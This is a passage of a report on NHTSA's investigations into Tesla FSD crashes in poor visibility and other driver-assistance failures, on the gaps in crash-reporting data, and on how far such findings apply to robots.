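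FSD relies entirely on cameras. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and warn the driver. The agency opened its investigation in October 2024 because of four crashes. When it upgraded the investigation in March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the investigation covered about 3.2 million vehicles.

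In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not recognise common conditions such as glare, or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. In further crashes in similar conditions, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

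BRAVO's measures of confidence test for a related weakness, and fog was among the hardest conditions in RoboDrive too.

The investigation was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a long list of questions. It asks how far away the system can detect objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and requests material about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD could no longer see properly, or that they had to intervene. A perception contest could not have revealed this problem, which depends on what the driver understands as well as on the model.

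Other investigations concern failures in which visibility may have played no part:

- **Stopped vehicles.** Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that cars using the driver-assistance software openpilot hit stopped vehicles in five crashes. Besides the three deaths, 11 people were injured.
- **Traffic violations.** The agency is examining more than 50 reports of violations by cars using FSD, according to Reuters' *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. NHTSA says that the behaviour seems to be most common at intersections.
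- **Unexpected braking.** Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency ended this investigation because drivers faced little demonstrated hazard. That is reassuring about accidental braking, but an attacker could choose a place where sudden braking is dangerous.

### What crash records leave out

Many of the agency's cases start from crash reports that it requires manufacturers to submit under a standing order. In a letter, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) calls the order the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation. The data is useful for finding problems but much less useful for measuring how common they are.

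The order covers crashes, not near misses. Under its current version, NHTSA requires a report if, for example, a crash sends someone to hospital. A car that runs a stop sign at an empty crossing therefore does not appear in the data, and someone else has to report it to the agency. In September 2026, a petitioner alleged that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and linked to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records only that the agency will evaluate the allegation.

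Some crashes are missing because the manufacturer never learned about them. According to NHTSA, if a car transmits little data, its crash may go unreported unless the owner mentions that the system had been on within 30 seconds of the crash. A company whose cars send detailed data may therefore appear to have more crashes than a competitor whose cars send almost none. Even Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying FSD crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

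The reports that NHTSA does receive can be incomplete, unverified or duplicated, according to its *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions*. Parts may also be redacted as confidential business information. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the question of how much the public can learn from such records. A report that a system was engaged does not show that it caused the crash, and the details needed to determine the cause may be redacted.

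Crash counts also can't be converted to crash rates without mileage data, which NHTSA says manufacturers hold but do not routinely report. Nine crashes in poor visibility would be more alarming if drivers rarely used FSD in such conditions than if they had driven millions of miles in them. The July 2026 letter to Tesla includes a request for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather, so the answer would not be enough to calculate a crash rate for fog.

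The agency's documents on FSD and poor visibility mention no attacker. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried an attack, because crash records would reveal one only if an investigator noticed something like a sticker on a sign and connected it to the crash.

### Why the results may not apply to robots

The sign tests and crash records all concern road vehicles, so applying them to robots requires some guesswork. The agency's order does not cover a delivery robot in a hospital or a robotic arm in a factory.

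A slow indoor robot has more time than a car to recognise an object and can usually stop safely if it cannot identify it, so it should be harder to hide something from the robot for long enough to cause harm. Misleading signs could be a greater danger, particularly for a robot that treats written text as instructions. If the robot stores what it reads, a false sign might have to mislead it only once, as with the cars that store traffic signs.

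Interference with sensors is harder to judge because the air hockey simulator interrupted tracking only at random. A fair test would use complete robots from several manufacturers, with their safety systems switched on, and count wrong movements as well as wrong detections. It would also need far more than three runs per attack.
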